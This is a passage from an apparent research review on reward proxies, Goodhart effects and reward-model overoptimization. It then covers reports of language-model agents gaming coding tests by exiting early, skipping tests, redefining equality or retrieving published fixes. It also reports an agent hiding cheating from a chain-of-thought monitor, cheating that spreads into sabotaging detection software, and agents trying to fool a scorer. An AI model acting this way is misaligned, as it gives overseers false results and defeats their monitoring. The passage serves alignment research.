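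The experiment also did not compare a true objective with a proxy. The agent planned how to move boxes onto targets, but the study did not separate the goal of solving the puzzle from the goal of putting boxes on targets. Experiments on goal misgeneralization identified which goal an agent pursued but seldom established whether it planned. To test the compression arguments, researchers would need to determine both whether an agent plans and which goal it pursues.

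### What an agent loses without proxies

An agent without proxies can still have a short description, because it doesn't have to store every useful subgoal. It does have to work out the ones it needs, which mainly adds to its running time.

Encoding the true objective instead of a proxy probably adds little length if the agent already has a concept of that objective. In the invented example, replacing three proxies with a pointer saved 45 bits, and replacing the single perfect proxy added only 5. The increase is much larger, 385 bits, when the agent has nothing to point to and must encode the whole objective. A pointer also requires a world model good enough to contain the right concept. Every agent in the example had one, but a simple agent in a simple task might not need it.

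Running time is harder to save. General heuristics and stored conclusions help, but an agent that stores "get the key" has to notice when keys stop being useful. The stored conclusion is effectively a proxy if the agent never checks it, but checking at every step uses up much of the time saved. A sensible agent might check only when something unexpected happens, though it could then make errors in situations that look familiar.

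*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that networks learn simpler mappings faster, which fits Ruthenis's view that proxies form first. Search is also hard to learn through small improvements, because much of the machinery has to be in place before any of it raises the reward. Designers can avoid this by building the search in, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. Hubinger and colleagues add that designers could then train the objective separately, as a prediction of the reward, but the network could still learn to base that prediction on either doors or redness.

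### Measuring the length of a goal

Nobody has measured how many bits each goal takes to encode in an agent that could plausibly have learned either, but methods for measuring this exist. Marty and colleagues estimate a model's length by prequential coding, in which a learner predicts each label before seeing it. They add up its errors in bits and subtract the bits needed to encode the same labels once it has finished learning. The difference estimates how much the learner had to learn.

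Researchers could apply this to goals by copying an agent's network before any training on reward. They would teach one copy to recognise states that satisfy the true objective, and teach each other copy to recognise states that satisfy one likely proxy. The number of bits each copy had to learn would estimate the length of its goal for that particular network, without researchers having to choose a language. They would then train many agents on levels where all the goals coincide and test them on levels where the goals differ.

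If description length determines which goal agents learn, most agents should learn the goal with the shortest description. Teaching the network about exits beforehand should shorten the description of the true objective, so more agents should seek exits even if the reward and the training levels stay the same. If agents still pursue proxies once the true objective has the shortest description, something else must be the cause, perhaps running time or the order in which the agents learned their concepts.

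To separate those two causes, the researchers could vary how many internal steps the agent may take before each move. If time is the obstacle, agents allowed more steps should pursue the objective more often. If the order of learning is the obstacle, extra steps should make little difference, but introducing the concept of an exit before the first reward should help. Probes could check whether the agents were planning. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists signs of planning, including plans that cover several future steps, improve with further computation, and change when a route is blocked.

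## Does a proxy do more harm as the learner gets stronger?

If some proxy is likely to remain in the reward or in the agent, designers need to know how much damage it can do. A slightly wrong reward may do no harm when a weak learner never discovers where the reward and the true objective disagree, but a stronger learner might discover it. Theory shows that this harm is possible with almost any imperfect reward, but experiments find it only in some cases.

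### Proxies that cannot mislead

In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy would be safe however the learner went about improving on it. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

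A learner that moved from policy π to policy π′ would score higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. An unhackable proxy may give two policies equal value when the true reward does not, but it never reverses their order.

Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy | Hackable? | Reason |
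|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | One room never scores higher than two |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic scores higher than the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms really are worth more than one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom score higher than the kitchen, which is worth more |

Each of these robots either always cleans a given room or never does. If a robot can also act at random, even the first proxy fails. A robot that cleans only the attic, on 60 per cent of days, scores 0.6 on the proxy, while one that cleans the attic on 50 per cent of days and the kitchen every day scores 0.5. The owner would prefer the second robot, by 1.5 to 0.6.

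Skalse and colleagues considered environments with finitely many states and actions, where the learner can use any stochastic policy. They proved that two rewards are unhackable in such an environment only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

The proof is simplest for a learner that may pick a policy at random at the start and then keep it. Suppose two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, and neither reward is constant. They then share a best policy and a worst one. A mixture that follows the best policy with probability λ, and otherwise the worst, has a return that rises steadily with λ under both rewards. Suppose some other policy has the same return as the mixture with λ = 0.4 under the true reward, but the same return as the mixture with λ = 0.6 under the proxy. The mixture with λ = 0.5 then has a higher true return than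 that policy and a lower proxy return, so the rewards rank the two in opposite orders, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any two different values of λ, so every policy must match the same mixture under both rewards, and the two rankings are identical.

Potential-based shaping passes this test, since it preserves the ranking. A plain step bonus that changes the ranking at all does not.

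The result is weaker for a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic policies in a finite environment, because there are gaps between the policies. If the true reward is changed gradually until it reverses the order of two policies, then just before the first reversal it must give equal value to two policies it originally ranked differently. At that point it no longer distinguishes them, but it has not reversed the order of any pair. If all stochastic policies were available, some nearby pair would already have reversed order. Excluding poor stochastic policies does not weaken the result, which still holds among those within any fixed margin of the best.

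Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. It counts any reversal, however small the loss and however unlikely the learner is to encounter it. Even a reward for washing dishes counts as hackable because the agent could have solved climate change instead, although no agent is likely to come across that option while learning to wash dishes. If a proxy is hackable, then harm is possible, but showing that learning leads to that harm requires a separate argument.

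### Why true return rises and then falls

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) give such an argument in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The possible lists of these frequencies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and each corner is a deterministic policy. A reward is a direction in this space. A policy's return depends on how far it lies in that direction, and the angle between two rewards measures how much they differ.

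A learner in the interior can move straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true return if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the learner reaches a face and can raise the proxy return further only by moving along that face, which may lower the true return.

For example, a robot has ten hours a day for cleaning floors and shelves. Its proxy reward is 3 for an hour on floors and 1 for an hour on shelves, while the true reward is 1 and 2, respectively. Treated as vectors, the two rewards are 45 degrees apart.

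| Stage of training | Hours on floors | Hours on shelves | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Ten-hour limit reached | 7 | 3 | 24 | 13 |
| Best policy for the proxy | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 |

At first the robot gives up idle time, which raises both the proxy return and the true return. After that, it can do more floors only by doing fewer shelves. If the true values had been 2 for floors and 1 for shelves, this trade would also have raised the true return, from 17 to 20.

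Karwowski and colleagues tested proxies at various distances from the true reward in small grid worlds, random environments and branching trees. In 19.3 per cent of their experiments, the true return rose and then fell as the proxy was optimised harder. Drops were less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was small.

Their early-stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle. Training stops as soon as

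gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin θ × ‖R‖

where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector. For the cleaning robot, with θ at 45 degrees, the right-hand side is about 2.24. The proxy return rises by 3.16 per unit of distance on the way to the ten-hour limit and by only 1.41 after it, so training stops at the limit, with the true return at its peak of 13.

The rule is cautious because it protects against every true reward within the angle. A robot whose owner really did value floors more would also stop at the limit, with 17 instead of 20. In the experiments the rule prevented every drop, but it lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. If designers underestimate the angle, the guarantee fails. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

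### Sudden drops in larger agents

Stopping early is harder if the damage comes without warning. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks whose sizes differed by a factor of at least a hundred. Larger networks did worse on the true reward with five of the nine proxies, and the drop was sudden with four of those five.

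In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road. Stopping can earn a higher reward. Suppose merging slows all 20 cars to 25 metres per second. If one car stays parked while the other 19 drive at 30, the average rises to 28.5, even though the parked car never completes its journey.

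Like larger model size, longer training in Riverraid and finer control of the cars' acceleration lowered the true reward in the cases tested.

Pan and colleagues chose the proxies by hand, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often proxies fail. Some of the failures are also debatable. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" objective was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk, but the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. Many patients would consider that a success. In another version of Riverraid, a reward for surviving without shooting made larger agents better at the game itself.

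The sudden drops are the more worrying result, because tests on a small agent would not have shown how a larger one would behave. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller agent. Each detector they reported in full scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### A curve for reward models

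Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same effect in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people and defined the true, or "gold", reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which served to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The experimenters then trained a language model against each proxy and recorded its gold score. For reinforcement learning, the scores fitted

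R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the initial model. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the initial model's. The coefficient α reflects how useful the proxy is early on, and β reflects how quickly its errors reduce the gain. Both are fitted and depend on the reward model and its data. The formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

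The gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, it peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20. By d = 12.2 the gain has fallen back to zero, even though the proxy score may still be rising.

A different curve, d(α − βd), fitted best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. The experimenters chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

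Larger reward models and more data gave higher gold scores. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual precaution, only had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though the experimenters warn that this may depend on their settings.

The larger policy did not over-optimise more. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' results. The reason may be that their small networks couldn't carry out the harmful strategy at all, whereas both language models could already produce the answers that fooled the reward model. Two sizes are too few to settle the matter, but the results suggest that "stronger" should not simply mean "larger", since how far training optimised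 the proxy mattered more here than the size of the policy.

Later work supports the general shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning still fitted, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the logarithm may not be essential.

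Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, addressed a question that Gao and colleagues had left open, which is how the safe amount of training depends on the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, each possible answer has an independent reward drawn from a bell curve, and the gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons include at most 2M answers, and the model has no information about the rest. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the initial model cannot raise this ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

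In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted form explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. Collecting more comparisons lets designers allow the model to move only slightly further. If p is 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 24 per cent.

### A theorem about catastrophe

A model that passes its peak on these curves becomes less helpful, but not disastrously so. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an extreme case, in which an agent knows its environment and finds the best possible policy for a fixed proxy. The proxy scores outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

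They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between two reference levels. The upper level is the best that a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or people's preferences. An untrained robot, for instance, falls over and does nothing worse. The lower level, V̄, is the best expected result of expertly maximising an objective that contains no information about preferences. They expect V̄ to be much lower than the upper level, because a highly capable agent would rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose.

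To keep performance at or above V†, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

bits of information about the true reward. In this formula, p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the most attainable outcome. σ̄ is the standard deviation of performance at the lower level. D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how much a coin with probability a of heads differs from one with probability b. The factor 1/p arises because the designers don't know which outcomes will be attainable, so they have to identify enough safe ones to cover the possibilities.

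Suppose V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001 and p is one in a billion. D is then about 4, and the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 billion comparisons, over 13,000 times as many as Aouad and colleagues used. If p is one in ten, the minimum is only 40 bits. How strong a requirement the theorem sets therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured for a real task.

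The theorem also depends on strong assumptions. The basic version treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about a nearly identical one. A second version lets outcomes in the same group share a reward, and p becomes the attainability of the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would still be tiny for a coding agent if similar outcomes are about equally attainable. But if the agent could almost always reach one broad group, such as outcomes where it changes little, the minimum would shrink to a few bits. The theorem would then no longer show that a safe proxy is hard to find, although it might still be.

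The theorem also assumes that the designers fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and that what the agent can attain reveals nothing about their preferences. These assumptions exclude an agent like the one with the 20-bit pointer, which learns what people want as part of its world model, so its short goal doesn't contradict the theorem. Marklund and colleagues suggest learning preferences continually as a remedy. They also acknowledge that systems whose parameters no longer change after training are not explicitly optimising an objective of this kind, and they leave open the question of when such systems are safe.

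Their other result is more encouraging. Under a mild condition, however little information the designers can supply, some proxy optimised to some limited degree does better than the upper reference level. They call this Goldilocks' law, but it doesn't provide a way to find that degree of optimisation.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, replace the upper level with the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and the lower level with the value of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that breaks a vase leaves people just below the upper level, while a catastrophe takes them much of the way to the lower one. Comparing an agent with the best possible result, as much of the theory does, would miss this difference. The floor-cleaning robot peaked at 13 and ended at 10, still well above the 3 it started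 with, so even excessive training on a poor proxy left its owner better off.

### When a proxy is worth using

The philosopher Sven Neth criticises proxies in *Against Proxy Optimization* but gives a way to work out when they are worth using. He starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 theorem that if resources are limited and a proxy covers only some of the features that use them, maximising the proxy drives every other feature to its lowest possible level.

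In Neth's example, a society values happiness and beauty equally but can measure only happiness. The best attainable total is about 6.64, split evenly between the two. Maximising happiness alone gives about 4.25, with no beauty at all, so using the proxy lowers the total by about 2.4. If measuring beauty would lower it by more than that, the society does better to maximise happiness alone.

Whether the proxy beats doing nothing depends on the starting point. A society that starts with 2 units of each improves from 4 to 4.25, but one that starts with 3 of each falls from 6 to 4.25. Neth thinks the second case is more typical, because the world already has a reasonable balance of things people value. But his results concern the end of optimisation, and a proxy can do a lot of good before then. He suggests stopping when things start to get worse and looking for a better proxy. To do this, people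 only need to notice whether things are getting better or worse, which is easier than measuring the true objective exactly.

Many hand-supplied shortcuts are easier to manage than a learned judge of helpfulness. In the corridor, for example, designers can easily check whether the agent reaches the end, so they can use the bonus for the key to get training started and remove it if success stops improving. With a learned judge, they have no such check unless people keep evaluating the answers.

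Some errors never make further optimisation harmful. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Gao and colleagues show that when the proxy score rises by 1, the expected true reward rises by

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, each point gained on the proxy brings only half a point of real improvement, but stronger selection is still worthwhile. The gold scores in their experiments eventually fell, so the reward models must have had errors of another kind.

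A high correlation in ordinary behaviour is therefore not enough. In most of Pan and colleagues' tasks, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated even where agents exploited the proxy, and the correlation was weaker after training than near the start. Pairs of proxy and true rewards with a very high correlation showed no reward hacking. The cleaning robot shows how a moderate correlation can mislead. If all its possible schedules are equally likely, the correlation between proxy and true returns is about 0.33. But a strong learner will choose among the schedules that use all ten hours, and for those the correlation is −1. To predict whether a proxy will remain reliable, designers should measure its correlation with the true objective among the policies that score highest on the proxy.

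## What do language-model agents do when only the outcome is scored?

Developers now train their largest language models on tasks where only the result is scored, which tests the proposal to remove shortcuts in practice. A coding agent may write, run and revise a program over hundreds of steps, then receive a reward if the program passes a set of tests. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to program from this kind of reward. The reward includes no bonus for intermediate progress that agents could exploit, but they have still found many ways to pass the tests without doing the work.

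### A passed test is a proxy

A test suite checks only some of the inputs a program should handle. If the task is to sort any list of numbers and the suite contains ten lists, a program that stores the ten sorted lists passes every test and gets the same reward as one that can sort. Checking only the final answer to a mathematics problem has the same weakness, because a solution that relies on a lucky guess, or on two mistakes that cancel out, gets the same reward as a valid argument.

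In June 2026, Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting passed 91.2 per cent of tests under the usual conditions and 82.0 per cent under stricter ones. Cursor said that the usual score for its own model, Composer 2.5, reflected both coding ability and access to known fixes. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that Cursor also had another model review 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts on one benchmark, and that this model classified 63 per cent of the successful attempts as having retrieved a published solution.

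Clever solutions can be hard to distinguish from cheating. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, which avoids this problem by giving agents tests that contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass every test only by breaking a rule.

### How OpenAI's coding agents learned to cheat

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a reasoning model that learned to cheat during training on coding tasks. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it acts. This one found that it could make a program exit with the usual success signal before the tests ran, or make the testing software skip them. It often wrote openly in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat. In an excerpt that Rogero quotes, the model proposed to "circumvent verify to always return true".

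The experimenters used another model, GPT-4o, to look for cheating. It caught about 95 per cent of these two hacks when it could read the agent's chain of thought, but only 60 per cent when it saw just the agent's actions. They then penalised the agent during training when the monitor found a hack in its chain of thought. Under strong enough pressure, the agent kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its chain of thought.

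The penalty was also a proxy, because the experimenters wanted honest programs but rewarded chains of thought that the monitor did not flag. The evaluation organisation METR therefore suggests using a monitor to find exploits and then fixing the scoring program, without penalising the model for what the monitor flags. This improves the reward and keeps the chain of thought informative.

### Cheating without a reward

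METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes what OpenAI's o3 did on tests of programming and AI research. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and kept the timer from measuring how long the work took. In another task, o3 redefined "equals" so that every comparison with the right answer succeeded.

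An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, METR's main collection of software tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and did so in every run of one of those tasks. METR suggests the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function there, though the tasks were also harder. METR's detection methods probably missed some cases. When METR compared two of the methods on an older model, they found five cases of cheating in total, but both methods caught only two of them.

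METR points out that none of these scores affected o3's training, so o3 could gain no reward by cheating. METR explains the cheating as behaviour carried over from similar training tasks, where it had earned reward. Reward hacking during training can therefore leave an agent with a tendency that persists after the reward is gone, as goals from the first stage of training persisted in Brown and Young's mazes.

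METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat. METR ran one task 20 times with each of five prompts and counted how often o3's first response included a plan to cheat.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80 per cent |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95 per cent |
| Do not cheat | 80 per cent |
| Do not reward hack | 70 per cent |
| The results will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70 per cent |

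The differences are too small to mean much with 20 runs each, but none of the instructions came close to solving the problem. METR knew of only one case of a person cheating this way on its tasks, even though it paid people more for higher scores. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

A year later, cheating had become common enough to make METR's main measurement, the time horizon, almost meaningless. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. The model's measured time horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

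| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. When a training program that scores only the outcome fails to detect a hack, it follows the approach in the last row of the table and reinforces whatever the model did.

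### Scoring the steps

If the final test is unreliable, designers might score the reasoning that leads to it. A process reward model does this by estimating whether each step of a solution is correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical formula, in which x is the problem, z₁ to z_t are the steps so far, and q is the model's estimate that the latest step is correct:

r_t = log q(z_t is correct | x, z₁, …, z_t)

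When each step is scored, a mistake lowers the reward at the step where it occurs, so the learner doesn't have to infer which of a hundred steps ruined the answer. However, step labels are expensive. According to Yang and colleagues, people marked every step in the first large collection, and one group later combined human labels with cheaper automatic ones.

*ScalePRM* (2025) reports that a language model trained on mathematics did better on competition problems when its rewards came from a process reward model than when they came from the correct answers. The process reward model had learned from large amounts of machine-generated checking and provided rewards without access to the correct answers.

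The same experiments produced three kinds of reward hacking. In the first, the language model added an easier problem to the end of its response and solved that instead. The judge gave full marks for the easier solution, and accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero.

The second hack appeared when part of the reward was the share of steps that were correct. The language model divided simple operations into many tiny steps. A solution with two correct steps and one wrong one has a share of 67 per cent, but splitting the two correct steps into 19 raises it to 95 per cent without improving the argument. The third hack appeared when each correct step earned 1 divided by the total number of steps. The language model put its whole solution into a single step to earn the full 1.

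The logarithmic formula could also encourage long steps if training adds up the rewards. When q is 0.9 at every step, ten steps total about −1.05 and a single step about −0.11. A possible remedy for padding and merging, based on potential-based shaping, is to reward changes in the estimated chance of success and set the estimate to zero at the end. The total is then the same however the model divides its solution. This wouldn't have stopped the model from adding an easier problem, because that hack caused the whole answer to be misjudged.

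Other remedies make the judge harder to fool or limit when its scores count. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that counts rewards for reasoning only when the program also runs correctly. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), one network turns correct steps into subtly wrong ones and the judge learns to detect them. Such training is needed because judges often rely on superficial consistency, according to research reviewed in *Reward Under Attack* (2026).

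Rewarding individual steps doesn't always help. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested several ways of dividing solutions into steps and several kinds of judge, with three sizes of model and two sets of problems, and found that none gave a useful signal. A reward that seemed plausible for linear algebra was quite different from one for logic, so the designers would have had to supply new knowledge for each kind of task, which outcome-only reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

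### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that learning to cheat on coding tasks can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training runs that they knew it could exploit. Once the model had learned to cheat, it became more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. In one test, where it worked on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the software about 12 per cent of the time.

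Nobody had rewarded the model's bad behaviour. Rogero notes that training on human feedback then removed it from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. A test using conversations like those in the feedback training would therefore have made the model look safer than it was.

The experimenters also found an unusually easy remedy, called inoculation prompting. They told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated in almost every attempt, but misbehaviour on the other tests fell by 75 to 90 per cent. One likely explanation is that a model learns to disregard what people want when it cheats against its instructions, but not when it has permission to cheat. The reward and the hack are the same in both cases, so the reward alone can't explain what the model learned.

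In later experiments, reported in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), the most permissive prompt is a request to cheat whenever possible, to help the developers find weaknesses in their tasks. The most hostile is a warning that only "dangerously misaligned AIs" would cheat.

In an independent test, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a clear rise in misbehaviour in the training runs where the model learned to cheat and none in the others. With a permissive prompt, models that cheated scored about the same on misbehaviour as models that never had. The researchers then tried to get the same result without the prompt by first training a model on documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model defended this view in debates and under hostile questioning, but the belief did not prevent the rise in misbehaviour when the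 model learned to cheat. A belief that a model can state and defend may therefore have little influence on what it learns from reward.

Giving a model permission to cheat has limits as a remedy. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide the broader misbehaviour, so that a model behaves well until something in its prompt triggers the old behaviour. Training text may also introduce a tendency to cheat, even if a developer removes every shortcut from the reward. In preliminary work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents that discussed a model's tendency to cheat could raise or lower its rate of cheating, even though the documents contained no examples of it.

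### Does the model follow the scorer?

These studies show that models cheat, but a model may cheat because it has learned particular tricks or because it aims for a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents whatever grades it and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeker and an obedient model behave identically when the grader rewards what the designers intend, which is usually the case.

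Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model believed about its grader by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to its supervisor to be honest.

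| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Late in training | 87 per cent | 9 per cent |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In a wider set of 14 coding tests, the researchers attributed arbitrary preferences, such as for one kind of quotation mark, to different parties. The grader's influence generally rose during training. When the documents gave users and developers conflicting preferences, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more inclined to follow any document it read.

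The two versions of o3 came from a training run without safety training, and OpenAI released neither. The documents also seem to have made honesty more prominent in general, because both copies of the early version broke the promise much less often than the early version had without them. But comparing the two copies largely controls for this and does not rely on what the model writes about its reasons. The researchers also tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

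In a related experiment, *Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) trained models in an artificial environment called MoneyWorld, where a model could see a running total of its own gains, such as a balance. The models learned to raise this total at the expense of the real task, and did the same in new kinds of task. When the experimenters changed which actions raised the total, the models switched to those actions. Models trained without the display stayed honest.

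The training tasks concerned only money, but the effect extended to safety. A model that otherwise always chose the safe action chose an unsafe one when the display rewarded it, and returned to the safe action when the experimenters hid the display. Che and Wu found this in models of several sizes and families. Their environment is synthetic, though, and a displayed number is an easier target than a hidden grader. A model can learn to raise a number it sees without any concept of its own training.

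Agents have also shown great interest in a scorer they couldn't see. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked, not stealing the answers. Greenblatt (2026), a summary of the same title by one of the investigators, says that this was also the most common motive in the agents' own reasoning.

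Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they had found a way to produce the required answer without solving them. They expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained improperly, so they spent days looking for ways to fool that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, and the agents' existing answers would have passed.

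### Score, habit or misreading

Three explanations fit at least some of this behaviour. The model may pursue the score, choosing whatever it expects the scorer to reward. It may have learned habits, such as looking for stored answers, because they earned reward in training. Or it may have misread the task and believe the exploit is allowed. These explanations predict different results when experimenters change one thing at a time.

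| Change | Pursues the score | Has learned habits | Has misread the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model comes to believe that the scorer rewards something else | Behaviour follows the new belief | Little change | Little change if the instructions stay the same |
| The instructions clearly forbid the exploit | Cheating continues unless the model expects the scorer to penalise it | Cheating continues in familiar settings | Cheating stops |
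| Nothing suggests that anyone will score the work | Cheating stops | Cheating continues in familiar settings | Cheating continues |
| The only available exploit is unlike any in training | The model looks for it and uses it | The model rarely finds it | The model uses it if it seems permitted |

Misreading the task explains why the boat circled the lagoon, since that agent had no concept of a race, but it explains cheating by modern models less well. After o3 planned its hack of the graphics program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 consistently said its plan was fine, so misreading probably accounts for part of the cheating. A later study, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), tested five models on simple puzzles and found that they sometimes cheated even when the instructions explicitly forbade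 it.

There is good evidence for habits too. In one of METR's programming tasks, o3 often tried to read answers that it wrongly assumed were available. Habits need not involve cheating. Rogero recounts how OpenAI trained a model with a reward for a "nerdy" personality, and the reward happened to give higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins. The model mentioned goblins more often, OpenAI trained later models on its replies, and the habit spread to those models. Habit can explain this behavior without assuming that the models were thinking about a score.

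But fixed habits can't easily explain why a late version of o3 kept or broke the same promise depending on what it believed about the grader. This result counts against Turner's prediction that reinforcement learning wouldn't by itself turn language models into reward seekers, though Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on some kinds of task and not others. In shard theory's terms, pursuing a score could be one of several drives, and coding tasks with visible tests could activate it.

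The Hugging Face agents are harder to classify. They adapted to a scorer they had not encountered before, but some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent pursuing only its own score would not do. They may have had little to lose, because many of them believed they were already disqualified. The investigators also relied on often unreliable AI agents to analyse much of the record, and a model's written reasons may not be the real causes of its behaviour.

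A goal of scoring well also fits the argument about description length. If a model already has a concept of its grader, the goal of scoring well with that grader can be described about as briefly as the goal of doing what the designers want. The model doesn't need to store a list of tricks, because it can work out what each scorer rewards as it goes. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* makes a similar point about simplicity and describes related goals that would do equally well in training, such as having each action reinforced or being chosen for deployment.

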